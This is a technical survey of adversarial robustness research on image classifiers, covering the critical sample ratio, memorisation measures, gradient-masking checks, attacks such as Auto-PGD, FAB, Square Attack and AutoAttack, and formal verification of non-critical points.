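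They then used it on image networks with thousands of input values. For a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while 5 million random draws took about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever class changes were common enough for random sampling to measure. CIFAR-10 needed more random steps per level than the handwritten digits did, probably because its images have about four times as many input values.

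The probability can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier as it trained to resist perturbations of up to 0.1. Its resistance to perturbations of up to 0.2 improved, but its resistance to perturbations of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

If the estimate is above zero, the method has found at least one adversarial example, which proves that the sample is critical. An estimate of zero means only that the probability appears to be below the minimum, so Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss examples a deliberate attacker could find.

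The linear example shows how large this gap can be. A large-deviation estimate puts the probability of a class change at about 1 in 10^656. FGSM finds the adversarial example with one gradient, whereas splitting would need about 656 levels, or more than 6 billion network evaluations with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000. With the minimum of e^−250 that Webb and colleagues used for the digit classifier, splitting would stop after about 109 levels and return zero.

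They suggest replacing the random steps with Langevin or Hamiltonian steps, which would let the points follow the gradient. Each level could then need fewer steps, but the number of levels would stay the same.

### Sampling and restarts at equal cost

None of these four papers compares a sampler with PGD plus random restarts using the same number of gradient computations. Wang and colleagues come closest with AI-FGSM and HMCAM, but neither is a true sampler. Ding and colleagues tested Langevin sampling against PGD and found PGD far stronger, though the temperatures and noise they used put the sampler at a disadvantage. Webb and colleagues compared splitting to uniform random draws, an exact verification method, and a certification method that can confirm only some of the robust images, but they did not compare it to a gradient attack.

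Restarts have a good theoretical advantage for finding a single adversarial example. Suppose a Langevin sampler must cross a region without adversarial examples to reach one that has them, and the loss has to drop by 1 along the way. The crossing time grows roughly as e^(1/τ), where τ is the temperature, which is a factor of about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Raising the temperature makes crossing easier, but in a box with thousands of dimensions, it also makes the sampler more likely to return to the vast number of points with ordinary margins.

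A restart jumps to a new region without crossing the low-loss area, so its chance of success doesn't depend on how far the loss drops there. Simulated annealing, which starts hot and gradually cools, is a compromise, but it uses many gradient evaluations in the hot phase, where it finds few adversarial examples.

Restarting PGD cannot replace sampling for measuring how common adversarial examples are. On a two-class linear classifier, PGD succeeds every time both on an image where a third of the points in the box change the predicted class and on one where only 1 in 10^656 do.

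## Critical samples as a measure of a network's complexity

Arpit and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio (CSR) to study whether neural networks memorise their training data. Earlier work had shown that a network can fit images with completely random labels, where there is no pattern to learn, and Arpit and colleagues wanted to know whether networks learn from real data in the same way. They defined memorisation as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and used the CSR to compare the functions that networks learn from noise and from real images.

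### From decision boundaries to complexity

Their argument has four steps:

1. A function that divides the input space into more decision regions is more complex.
2. More regions mean denser decision boundaries in the part of the space where the data lie.
3. Where boundaries are denser, more data points have one within a distance r.
4. LASS finds such points, so a higher measured CSR indicates a more complex function.

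"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" compares boundary density with a classic measure of capacity, the ability to fit arbitrary labels. A function needs a boundary between neighbouring points to give them different labels, so a function with denser boundaries can fit more arbitrary labels.

### Real images, random inputs and random labels

Arpit and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 4,096 ReLUs on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They made noisy versions of both datasets by replacing some or all of the images with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and variance as the real data (randX), or by replacing the true labels with random ones (randY).

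Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real data, pure noise inputs or fully random labels, and measured the critical sample ratio (CSR) on validation data throughout training. Both noise-trained networks had a higher CSR than the one trained on real data. In all three, the CSR rose gradually and then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that networks learn more complex functions as training goes on.

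They then corrupted only 20% to 80% of the training data. More noise led to a higher CSR and lower validation accuracy on both datasets. With random labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training data. As the network fitted the wrong labels, validation accuracy fell and the CSR rose sharply. This is their best evidence, because the architecture, radius and validation images stay the same within a run.

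On the training data, the CSR rose at first and then fell. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing training points away from the boundary even after the network classifies them correctly. Training doesn't directly push validation points away, so they are better for detecting lasting changes in the function.

Some of the fall could also come from LASS missing critical samples that still exist, because the softmax gradient can round to zero if training enlarges the logits. Repeating the measurement with the negative margin as the loss would show how much of the fall is real.

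### Training on critical samples

Arpit and colleagues also used LASS, with its default settings, to generate adversarial examples for training. They gave these examples a weight of 0.2 to 0.7 and combined them with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

They judged each regularisation method by its final training accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and its best validation accuracy with the true labels. A good method keeps the first low without reducing the second. Dropout did this better than weight decay or added noise, and dropout combined with LASS examples did best. They did not test LASS examples without dropout, so the contribution of the adversarial examples alone is unknown.

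A flexible enough network could still fit random labels despite the adversarial examples. On a scale of 0 to 255, any two different images differ by at least one level in some pixel, so the boxes of radius 0.3 around them never overlap, and the network could give each box its own label. The adversarial examples probably slow memorisation, because the network has to fit each random label throughout a small region instead of at one point.

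### The 2024 reproduction

The ecntu reproduction, by one person, confirmed only part of the result. Its author trained the convolutional network for 141 epochs (passes through the data) on each of the three CIFAR-10 datasets and measured the CSR on 500 ordinary test images every ten epochs. As training progressed, the network trained on random labels had a higher CSR than the one trained on real data, which matches the original. But the CSR of the real-data network stayed roughly constant instead of rising, and the author reports a CSR of zero throughout for the network trained on noise inputs.

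The code correctly searches by raising the loss on the predicted class. It used a radius of 40/255, although the saved files are labeled 45. Apart from a little noise, its ten steps can move a pixel by only 2.5/255 in total, so the measured values are closer to a critical sample ratio (CSR) at a radius of about 2.5/255.

The ratio of zero probably comes from testing on ordinary photographs. A network trained only on noise may assign every photograph to the same class, with no boundary near any of them. Such a network would be right exactly 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, and the author reports an accuracy of around 10%. The same architecture produced a non-zero ratio with random labels, which counts against the author's suspicion that the network had too little capacity.

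The noise also differed from that of Arpit and colleagues, who matched theirs to the data. It had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about four times the spread of images on a scale from 0 to 1. The author tried other seeds, other radii and the training set without success. The zero line in the published plot comes from fixed values, not saved measurements.

Arpit and colleagues do not say whether they tested their own noise-input network on noise or on photographs, so the reproduction casts some doubt on the random-input result but doesn't refute it.

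### Simple functions with high ratios

A linear classifier with two classes has a single flat boundary, yet its CSR can be close to 1. Suppose it has n inputs, each with a slope of +1 or −1. Let the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the boundary pass through the middle of the data. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.25√n, while the best corner of the box changes it by rn. The CSR is the probability that a normal variable falls within

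rn / (0.25√n) = 4r√n

standard deviations of its mean.

| Image | Number of inputs | CSR at r = 0.3/255 | CSR at r = 1/255 | CSR at r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 10% | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 21% | 62% | practically 100% |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 93% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

The boundary is equally simple in every cell. Only the radius and the size of the image change.

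Two linear classifiers can also have very different ratios at the same radius and image size. Suppose every slope is +1, so the classifier responds to overall brightness. Suppose also that all the pixels of an image brighten or darken together. The score then has a standard deviation of 0.25n, and the CSR at r = 0.3/255 is only 0.4%. This classifier relies on differences between images that are large compared with the box, while the classifier in the table relies on fine detail.

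This suggests another explanation for the results with random labels. A network cannot fit random labels using broad patterns that many images share, so it has to rely on small details that distinguish individual images. Relying on these details could raise its CSR even if the number of decision regions stayed the same.

A function can memorise the whole training set and still have a CSR of zero on that set. The boxes around the training images don't overlap, so the function could assign a random label to each box and be constant inside it.

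The last step of the argument depends on the search, because LASS only gives a lower bound on the number of critical samples and may miss more of them in some networks than in others. If networks trained on real data are more confident than those trained on noise, which seems likely, rounding would cause LASS to miss more of their critical samples, and the measured difference in CSR would be too large.

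The best reply to these objections is to compare only networks with the same architecture, using the same images, radius and search. The CSR then only has to rank functions, not measure complexity on an absolute scale. Arpit and colleagues largely did this, and they reached the same conclusions at other radii. Such a comparison rules out image size as an explanation, but the networks can still differ in confidence and in how much they rely on fine detail. Counting how often the predicted class changes along straight lines between images would test more directly whether one network has more decision regions than another.

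### Noisy labels

Researchers soon used the CSR to argue that their training methods produce simpler functions. In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018) tracked local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates the number of directions in which data spread out around a point. On data with wrong labels, this dimensionality first fell, then rose as the network began to fit those labels. Their method, D2L, detects this turning point and from then on trains the network on a mixture of the given labels and the network's own predictions.

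Ma and colleagues measured the critical sample ratio (CSR) of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% and 60% wrong labels. D2L had a clearly lower CSR than five other methods, and they conclude that a simpler function generalises better. The accuracies support this only weakly, because D2L was barely more accurate than one of those methods, forward correction, which adjusts for how often each class gets mislabelled. At 40% wrong labels, D2L reached 83.36%, forward correction 82.84% and ordinary training 73.51%. At 60%, D2L reached 72.84% and forward correction 72.41%.

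D2L may also make critical samples harder to find, because it trains the network partly on its own predictions, which tends to increase confidence. The given label has a weight of exp(−λq), and the network's prediction has the remaining weight. Here λ grows from 0 to 1 during training, and q is the current dimensionality divided by its lowest earlier value. By the end of training, the given label's weight is at most about 0.37 unless the dimensionality has reached a new low.

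*A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Luo, Zhu and Pfister, 2019) reports the lowest CSR for a method that penalises differences between a network's predictions on two randomly altered copies of an image. The paper shows that this penalty estimates the squared size of the network's slopes when the alterations are small and Gaussian. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used random crops and flips instead.

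With 60% of the labels wrong, their error rate was 6.42%, compared with 27.16% for D2L, although they used a much larger network. The penalty is meant to smooth the decision boundary, so the low CSR mainly confirms that it did, and doesn't show that a simpler boundary caused the lower error.

### Links with generalisation

A better test compares different parts of the data within one network, so the architecture, radius and search stay the same. Li, Dasarathy and Berisha (2020), in *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing*, divided the training images of three datasets into clusters and trained a MobileNet-v2 image network on each dataset without regularisation. They used LASS to measure the CSR of each cluster and compared it with the gap between test and training error, which is a sign of overfitting when it is large.

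The CSR was higher in clusters with a larger gap, but also where the classes overlapped more. Li and colleagues estimated this overlap from the data alone, as a lower bound on the error rate of the best possible classifier. Overlap could explain the link between CSR and overfitting, because it puts boundaries near more images and also makes test errors more common. The last column below, calculated from their published correlations, shows how much of the link remains when the overlap estimate is held constant.

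| Dataset | Clusters | CSR and error gap | CSR and overlap | CSR and error gap at constant overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The paper also reports the first SVHN correlation as 0.61, which would lower the last figure in that row to 0.37. Overlap explains much of the link on CIFAR-100 and less on CIFAR-10, but the CSR provides some extra information about overfitting on all three datasets. The overlap estimate is imprecise, so the true remaining correlations may be smaller.

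*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* uses the CSR as a rough measure of complexity in a study of why networks generalise. Its main subject is how likely a network with random weights is to produce a particular labelling of a dataset. These probabilities can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the likely labellings tend to have few errors.

For the CSR experiment, the researchers used handwritten digits divided into two classes. They made 100 labellings of 10,000 training images, with between 0 and 10,000 errors, and 500 labellings that were correct on the training images but had varying numbers of errors on 100 test images. They trained networks to reproduce the labellings and measured the networks' CSR. Labellings with a higher CSR had more errors and were less likely to be produced by a network with random weights.

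This nearly repeats the random-label experiment, since adding errors to a labelling is the same as corrupting labels. With two classes, the CSR also can't keep rising with the number of errors. A labelling with 10,000 errors swaps the two classes everywhere and has the same boundary as the correct one, so the CSR should peak at around 5,000 errors and then fall. The link with probability is more informative because the researchers estimate that probability without searching for adversarial examples.

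### Measuring memorisation one example at a time

Later research on memorisation mostly scores individual training examples. The usual reference is a score that Feldman and Zhang proposed in 2020. For an image x_i with label y_i in a training set S, it is

mem(i) = P[network trained on S gives y_i] − P[network trained on S without example i gives y_i]

If networks classify an image correctly 100% of the time when they have trained on it and 10% of the time when they haven't, the image's score is 0.9. Estimating these scores takes thousands of training runs, so researchers have looked for substitutes that take less compute.

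Arpit and colleagues proposed loss-sensitivity in the same paper as the critical sample ratio (CSR). It measures how much the average loss later in training would change if a training image changed slightly. They calculated it by backpropagating through the training steps of a small network on 1,000 shrunken images of digits. With real data, only some images had a high sensitivity, while with random data nearly all did.

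Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, use the curvature of the loss around each image. At every epoch, their program computes the loss gradient at the image x and at a nearby point x + hv, where v is a random list of +1s and −1s. The score is the average of

‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²

over several draws of v and all epochs. Averaging over epochs is useful because the loss around a memorised image can become almost flat by the end of training.

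Without weight decay during training, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels. The reference scores missed these pairs, probably because removing one copy from the training set often leaves the other.

*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri et al., 2025) proposed cumulative sample loss, which adds up an image's loss over training. A network learns typical images early, so their total stays low, while unusual or mislabelled images keep a high loss for longer. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that average cumulative loss bounds average memorisation, under assumptions about how training converges. Training computes these losses anyway, so the score needs almost no extra compute. Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that calculating curvature takes about 14 times as much compute.

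They compared several measures with the reference scores for every training image.

| Measure | CIFAR-100, cosine similarity | CIFAR-100, correlation | ImageNet, cosine similarity | ImageNet, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Curvature | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Loss-sensitivity | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

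The correlations are a better guide than cosine similarity, which is often high for two lists of positive numbers even if they rank the images quite differently. On the 5,000 most memorised CIFAR-100 images, curvature has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the reference but a correlation of only 0.16. Cumulative loss does best on both datasets. Loss-sensitivity is nearly as good on CIFAR-100 but poor on ImageNet.

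Cumulative loss and curvature perform more similarly when the task is to find wrong labels. With 10% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, Ravikumar and colleagues found that cumulative loss ranked a mislabelled image above a correctly labelled one 98.97% of the time, and curvature did so 98.92% of the time. Garg and colleagues had reported only 84.3% for curvature on the same dataset with the same share of wrong labels, so the training set-up evidently matters far more here than the choice between these two measures.

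*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (Ravikumar, Soufleri et al., 2026) replaces the loss with the size of its gradient with respect to the input, which is the gradient FGSM uses. Adding this up during training gives the cumulative sample gradient. The input gradients rise, peak and then decline, much as the CSR on training data does. Their peak coincides with a peak in the size of the network's weights, so one can stop training there without a validation set. The paper reports that the method is about 10 times as fast as cumulative loss and 140 times as fast as curvature. Much of the saved compute comes from stopping early.

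These measures do not replace the CSR, because they answer a different question and need different information.

| Measure | What it scores | Needs labels | Needs records from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | A network on a dataset | No | No |
| Curvature | Each training example | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative sample loss | Each training example | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative sample gradient | Each training example | Yes | Yes |

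The CSR can therefore compare finished networks on unlabelled images, but it cannot identify which training images a network has memorised.

Memorisation and closeness to a boundary are nonetheless related. Ravikumar and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 images with higher memorisation scores needed smaller changes, in straight-line distance, before the network changed its answer, which supports the idea that memorising data brings boundaries closer to that data. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) considers the L-infinity distance to an adversarial example as a memorisation score but uses the training step after which the network always classifies an image correctly. It checked its candidate measures on only 150 CIFAR-100 images, training one network with each image and one without it, so each reference score could only be −1, 0 or 1.

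Newer work has adopted the training-based measures. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses cumulative loss, and *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the curvature measure to image generators. The CSR does not apply to image generators because they have no predicted class and so no decision boundary. For these models, the difference in curvature between training and validation images can be used to decide when to stop training, whereas memorisation cannot be detected from the validation loss alone.

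Suppliers of training data can also manipulate memorisation scores. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, consider a market where highly memorised examples sell for more. A seller can raise the scores by replacing images with their matrix pseudoinverses, which requires no knowledge of the buyer's network. The attack worked on three image datasets, and it also worked on substitutes for these scores, such as curvature. A high score can therefore identify an example as unusual without showing that it is useful.

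## How far to trust a search that finds nothing

The ratios in the previous section count every image on which LASS failed as non-critical, but a failed search does not prove that the image is non-critical. Without a proof, the best reason to call a point non-critical is that several different kinds of search failed on it, even though each of them works on other points of the same network.

### Warning signs

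Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They list five warning signs, which translate into checks on a search for critical samples:

- Repeated steps should find at least as many critical samples as a single step.
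- A search with gradients should find at least as many as a search without them.
- With no limit on r, the search should find that every point is critical.
- Random points in the box should not reveal critical samples that the gradient search missed.
- A larger r should reveal more critical samples.

Running the search for more steps is a useful further check. If the number of adversarial examples found is still growing, the search hasn't finished. A stable count proves little, since different versions of PGD can all get stuck in the same way.

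The check on large radii can be made exact when pixels range from 0 to 1. At r = 0.5, every box contains the same uniformly grey image. Gomes (2022) uses this fact in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* to explain why an unlimited attack should always succeed. Running the network once on the grey image proves that every image with a different predicted class is critical. If the network predicts ten classes equally often, that is 90% of the images, so a search that reports a lower ratio at this radius has missed critical images.

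*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports figures for all five checks. Its defence, MAN, adds a second network that corrects the first one's predictions. MAN correctly classifies 82.72% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images. The table gives its accuracy under attack, at r = 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| PGD with 1 step, then with 40 | 76.81%, then 44.83% |
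| PGD examples made on another network, then on MAN itself | 70.13%, then 44.83% |
| PGD with a very large radius | 0% |
| 100,000 random points around each image that survived PGD | No adversarial examples |
| PGD at r = 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 | 44.83%, 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MAN does not mask its gradients. But AutoAttack, the set of attacks by Croce and Hein, lowered MAN's accuracy to 39.43%. Therefore, at least 12% of the images for which PGD found no adversarial example had one in the box.

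Some of these checks are weak. Random points in a box with thousands of dimensions almost never change the class, even when a single gradient step does, so a random search that finds no adversarial examples is little reassurance. The one-step test may also have been too easy to pass. If it used the same step size as the 40-step attack, 0.007, it moved less than a quarter of the radius, whereas FGSM would have moved the full radius.

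The paper's main results also contain a warning sign that its checks did not detect. An attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises straight-line distance reduced an ordinary PGD-trained network to 0.00% accuracy, so the stated distance limit of 0.5 apparently had no effect. The same attack left MAN at 43.17%, even though an attack with no effective limit should have reduced both networks to zero.

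Gomes reports clearer cases of searches missing adversarial examples. A network trained on FGSM examples at r = 16/255 classified 88.5% of images correctly after one gradient step of that size, compared with 71.0% of unchanged images. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. For a defence called Adversarial Interpolation, doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and accuracy was still 4.0% under PGD with no limit on the radius. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0% at 8/255.

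A network can also pass every check and still mask its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It had passed all five checks in its developers' evaluation. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs at r = 4/255, one version of the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the noise.

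A failed check therefore shows that the search is unreliable, but passing all of them doesn't show that the remaining points are non-critical.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, chooses its own step size. Each update takes an ordinary PGD step and mixes in some of the previous movement:

z = Π( x_t + η·sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + 0.75·(z − x_t) + 0.25·(x_t − x_(t−1)) )

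The step size η starts at 2r, enough to cross the whole box. In a run of 100 steps, the program reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The program did not halve η at the last review, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size η, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Large early steps explore the box, and smaller later steps refine the best result. The rule also breaks the cycles that trap ordinary PGD, because a search that alternates between two points raises the loss on only half its steps, so the program halves η at the next review.

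Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD matched or beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but on average it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than the strongest single version. Switching to the DLR loss made a much larger difference.

Like ordinary PGD, Auto-PGD can't start moving if its first gradient is zero, so it still needs a suitable loss and sometimes a random start.

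### The FAB attack

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the highest loss. It comes from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Each pass has four parts:

1. Treat every logit as linear around the current point, and estimate the distance at which each other class would overtake the predicted one, as for a linear classifier.
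2. Take the class with the shortest distance. Find the nearest point on its estimated boundary twice, once from the current point and once from the original image, keeping all pixels in their valid range.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two results, going slightly past the boundary. The weight on the second result is at most 10% and keeps the search from drifting away from the original.
4. If the class has changed, record the distance, then move a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.

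In the two-pixel example, the estimated distance is 0.075. Going 5% further takes the search to (0.421, 0.479), where the margin is −0.015 and the class is B. At the end, FAB looks for the boundary on the straight line between its best adversarial example and the original, which here gives the exact distance of 0.075.

FAB needs no radius. If it finds a distance for every image, the share of distances below any radius r is a lower bound on the CSR at r, so one run can replace a separate search at each radius. Each pass requires two evaluations of the network and a gradient for every class. A version that needs less computation considers only one other class at a time.

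Multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change FAB's path, so FAB avoids the rounding errors that large logits cause in the softmax. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits, at r = 8/255. PGD on cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

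However, FAB relies heavily on the slopes being accurate. If they are all zero, it has no estimated boundary to move to.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, search without gradients. Their method starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by r. It then repeats three steps:

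1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, randomly set all the pixels in the square to either the highest or the lowest value the box allows.
3. Keep the change if it lowers the margin, and otherwise undo it.

In a 10,000-step search, the area of the squares halves after steps 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000.

Square Attack keeps each improvement, which makes it far more effective than drawing independent random points. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, a random point changes the class with a probability below 1 in 10^196. If the squares are one pixel in size from the start, the search keeps the best combination of the three colours that it has tried for each pixel. Reducing the margin from 50 to zero then takes an average of about 3.3 tries per pixel, or roughly 3,300 evaluations of the network. FGSM needs only one gradient, so Square Attack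 is mainly useful where gradients fail.

Square Attack also works well on networks that round their inputs. When the two-pixel classifier rounds to the nearest tenth, every gradient is zero, but one of the four corners of the box changes the class. Square Attack tries corners, so it soon finds that one.

The search still fails on a wide plateau. In the earlier example where thousands of inputs had to move together before the margin changed, nearly every square would leave the margin unchanged, so the search would reject it.

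| Search | Rounding in the softmax | All logits flat at one point | Output that jumps | Wide plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Fails | Needs a random start | Partly works | Fails |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | Works | Needs a random start | Partly works | Fails |
| FAB | Works | Needs a random start | Can fail completely | Fails |
| Square Attack, using logits | Works | Works | Works best | Usually fails |

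### What AutoAttack found in 2020

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that targets nine other classes in turn, FAB with the same nine targets, and Square Attack. It succeeds if any of the four finds an adversarial example. If all four fail on an image, AutoAttack has used about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, its figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. In nine further tests on defences that use randomness, AutoAttack's figure was always lower than the published one, by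 more than 10 points in seven cases.

In those 13 cases, the original researchers had counted more than a tenth of all test images as robust only because their attacks had failed.

No single attack was reliable on every network. The table gives the robust accuracy that each one left on four of them.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
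|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang et al., CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan et al., CIFAR-10 | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao et al., CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry et al., digits | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The first network has very large logits, and only the attack on cross-entropy failed to handle them. The third network's output jumps as the input changes, and FAB found no adversarial examples for it. Square Attack did at least as well as the gradient attacks on all nine digit classifiers in the evaluation, so most of these classifiers probably had misleading gradients on some images.

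Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It can still miss many adversarial examples, as it did on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It allowed each attack at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (evaluations) and backward passes (gradients). For attacks that need a fixed radius, the benchmark tried ten radii to find the smallest one that worked.

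The score, called optimality, compares an attack with an imaginary best attack that always finds the shortest distance any of the tested attacks found. Let ρ be the accuracy on unchanged images, and let r_0 be the radius at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. If A is the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy against radius, up to r_0, and A* is the same area for the best attack, then

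optimality = (ρ·r_0 − A) / (ρ·r_0 − A*)

Suppose two correctly classified images have shortest known distances of 0.02 and 0.04. An attack that finds distances of 0.03 and 0.04 has an area of 0.035, compared with 0.03 for the best attack. Since r_0 is 0.04, the first attack's optimality is (0.04 − 0.035) / (0.04 − 0.03), or 50%.

The table gives results for L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10. The jumping network uses the same type of defence as the network by Xiao et al. above. AdvLib and TorchAttacks are software libraries.

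| Attack and implementation | Optimality, undefended network | Optimality, jumping network | Average over five networks | Gradients, undefended network | Runtime, undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with targets, original code | 99.5% | 94.7% | 97.6% | 659 | 626 s |
| Auto-PGD with targets, AdvLib | 99.4% | 92.7% | 96.8% | 621 | 169 s |
| PGD, AdvLib | 96.9% | 81.9% | 93.2% | 990 | 261 s |
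| FAB, AdvLib | 97.7% | 0.6% | 78.3% | 1,629 | 268 s |
| FGSM, TorchAttacks | 56.2% | 51.8% | 62.9% | 20 | 8 s |

FAB scored between 95% and 98% on the four other networks, so testing it only on those would have hidden its weakness. The two versions of Auto-PGD found almost equally short distances on the undefended network, but one took nearly four times as long as the other.

An attack's implementation can affect the result more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, the original implementation of untargeted Auto-PGD scored 39.1%, compared with 97% for the AdvLib version. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR loss. The TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD was among the best when given images one at a time, but when given batches it stopped after one evaluation and computed no gradients. A count of critical samples based on the batch run would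 have been close to zero. Recording the number of gradients computed per image catches this kind of error.

A high optimality score doesn't prove that the distances are close to the true ones. If every attack in the benchmark misses the same nearby adversarial example, the imaginary best attack misses it too.

### Proving that a point is not critical

Formal verification can prove that no point in the box changes the predicted class. A simple method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take in the box, layer by layer. If the lowest possible margin is positive, the point is not critical. For the two-pixel classifier at r = 0.05, the margin must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves that the point is not critical.

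In deeper networks, these ranges can be too wide. Suppose one input can change by u, between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is

0.05 + ReLU(u + 0.2) − ReLU(u + 0.1)

The first ReLU's output lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the second's between 0 and 0.2. Combining the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.05, so the method can't decide. The true margin is always 0.15, because the two outputs rise and fall together by the same amount.

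Splitting the range of u in half solves the problem. For u between −0.1 and 0, the lowest margin is 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.05. For u between 0 and 0.1, it is 0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.05. Both are positive, which proves that the point is not critical.

An exact verifier, such as the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, keeps splitting the problem until it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. If 50 ReLUs could each be on or off, there are up to 2^50 combinations, about 10^15, although good bounds rule out most of them early. Verifiers therefore need a time limit, and the images that exceed it remain undecided.

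Verification doesn't need useful gradients, so masking can't distort its results. Its main limitation is network size. In 2020, Croce and Hein described exact verification as too computationally demanding for large networks with ordinary training. Training a network to be easy to verify helps a great deal but usually restricts what the network can learn.

### A three-way count for one dataset

A report on critical samples can combine searches and verification as follows:

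1. Fix the network, the radius, the pixel scale and the valid range, and record the predicted class of every image.
2. Run several different searches on every image, including one without gradients. Save each adversarial example and check it with a separate program.
3. Apply the checks for gradient masking. If one fails, improve the search and repeat step 2.
4. Run a verifier, with a time limit, on every image where all the searches failed.
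5. Report the shares of images that are proved critical, proved non-critical and undecided.

Published figures for one digit classifier come close to this. Its developers trained it to be easy to verify, and Croce and Hein tested it at r = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network correctly classified 9,838 of the 10,000 test images. AutoAttack failed on 9,396 of those, and verification had proved at least 9,332 of them robust.

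| Result | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved critical | 442 | 4.42% |
| Proved non-critical | 9,332 | 93.32% |
| Undecided, correctly classified | 64 | 0.64% |
| Undecided, misclassified | 162 | 1.62% |

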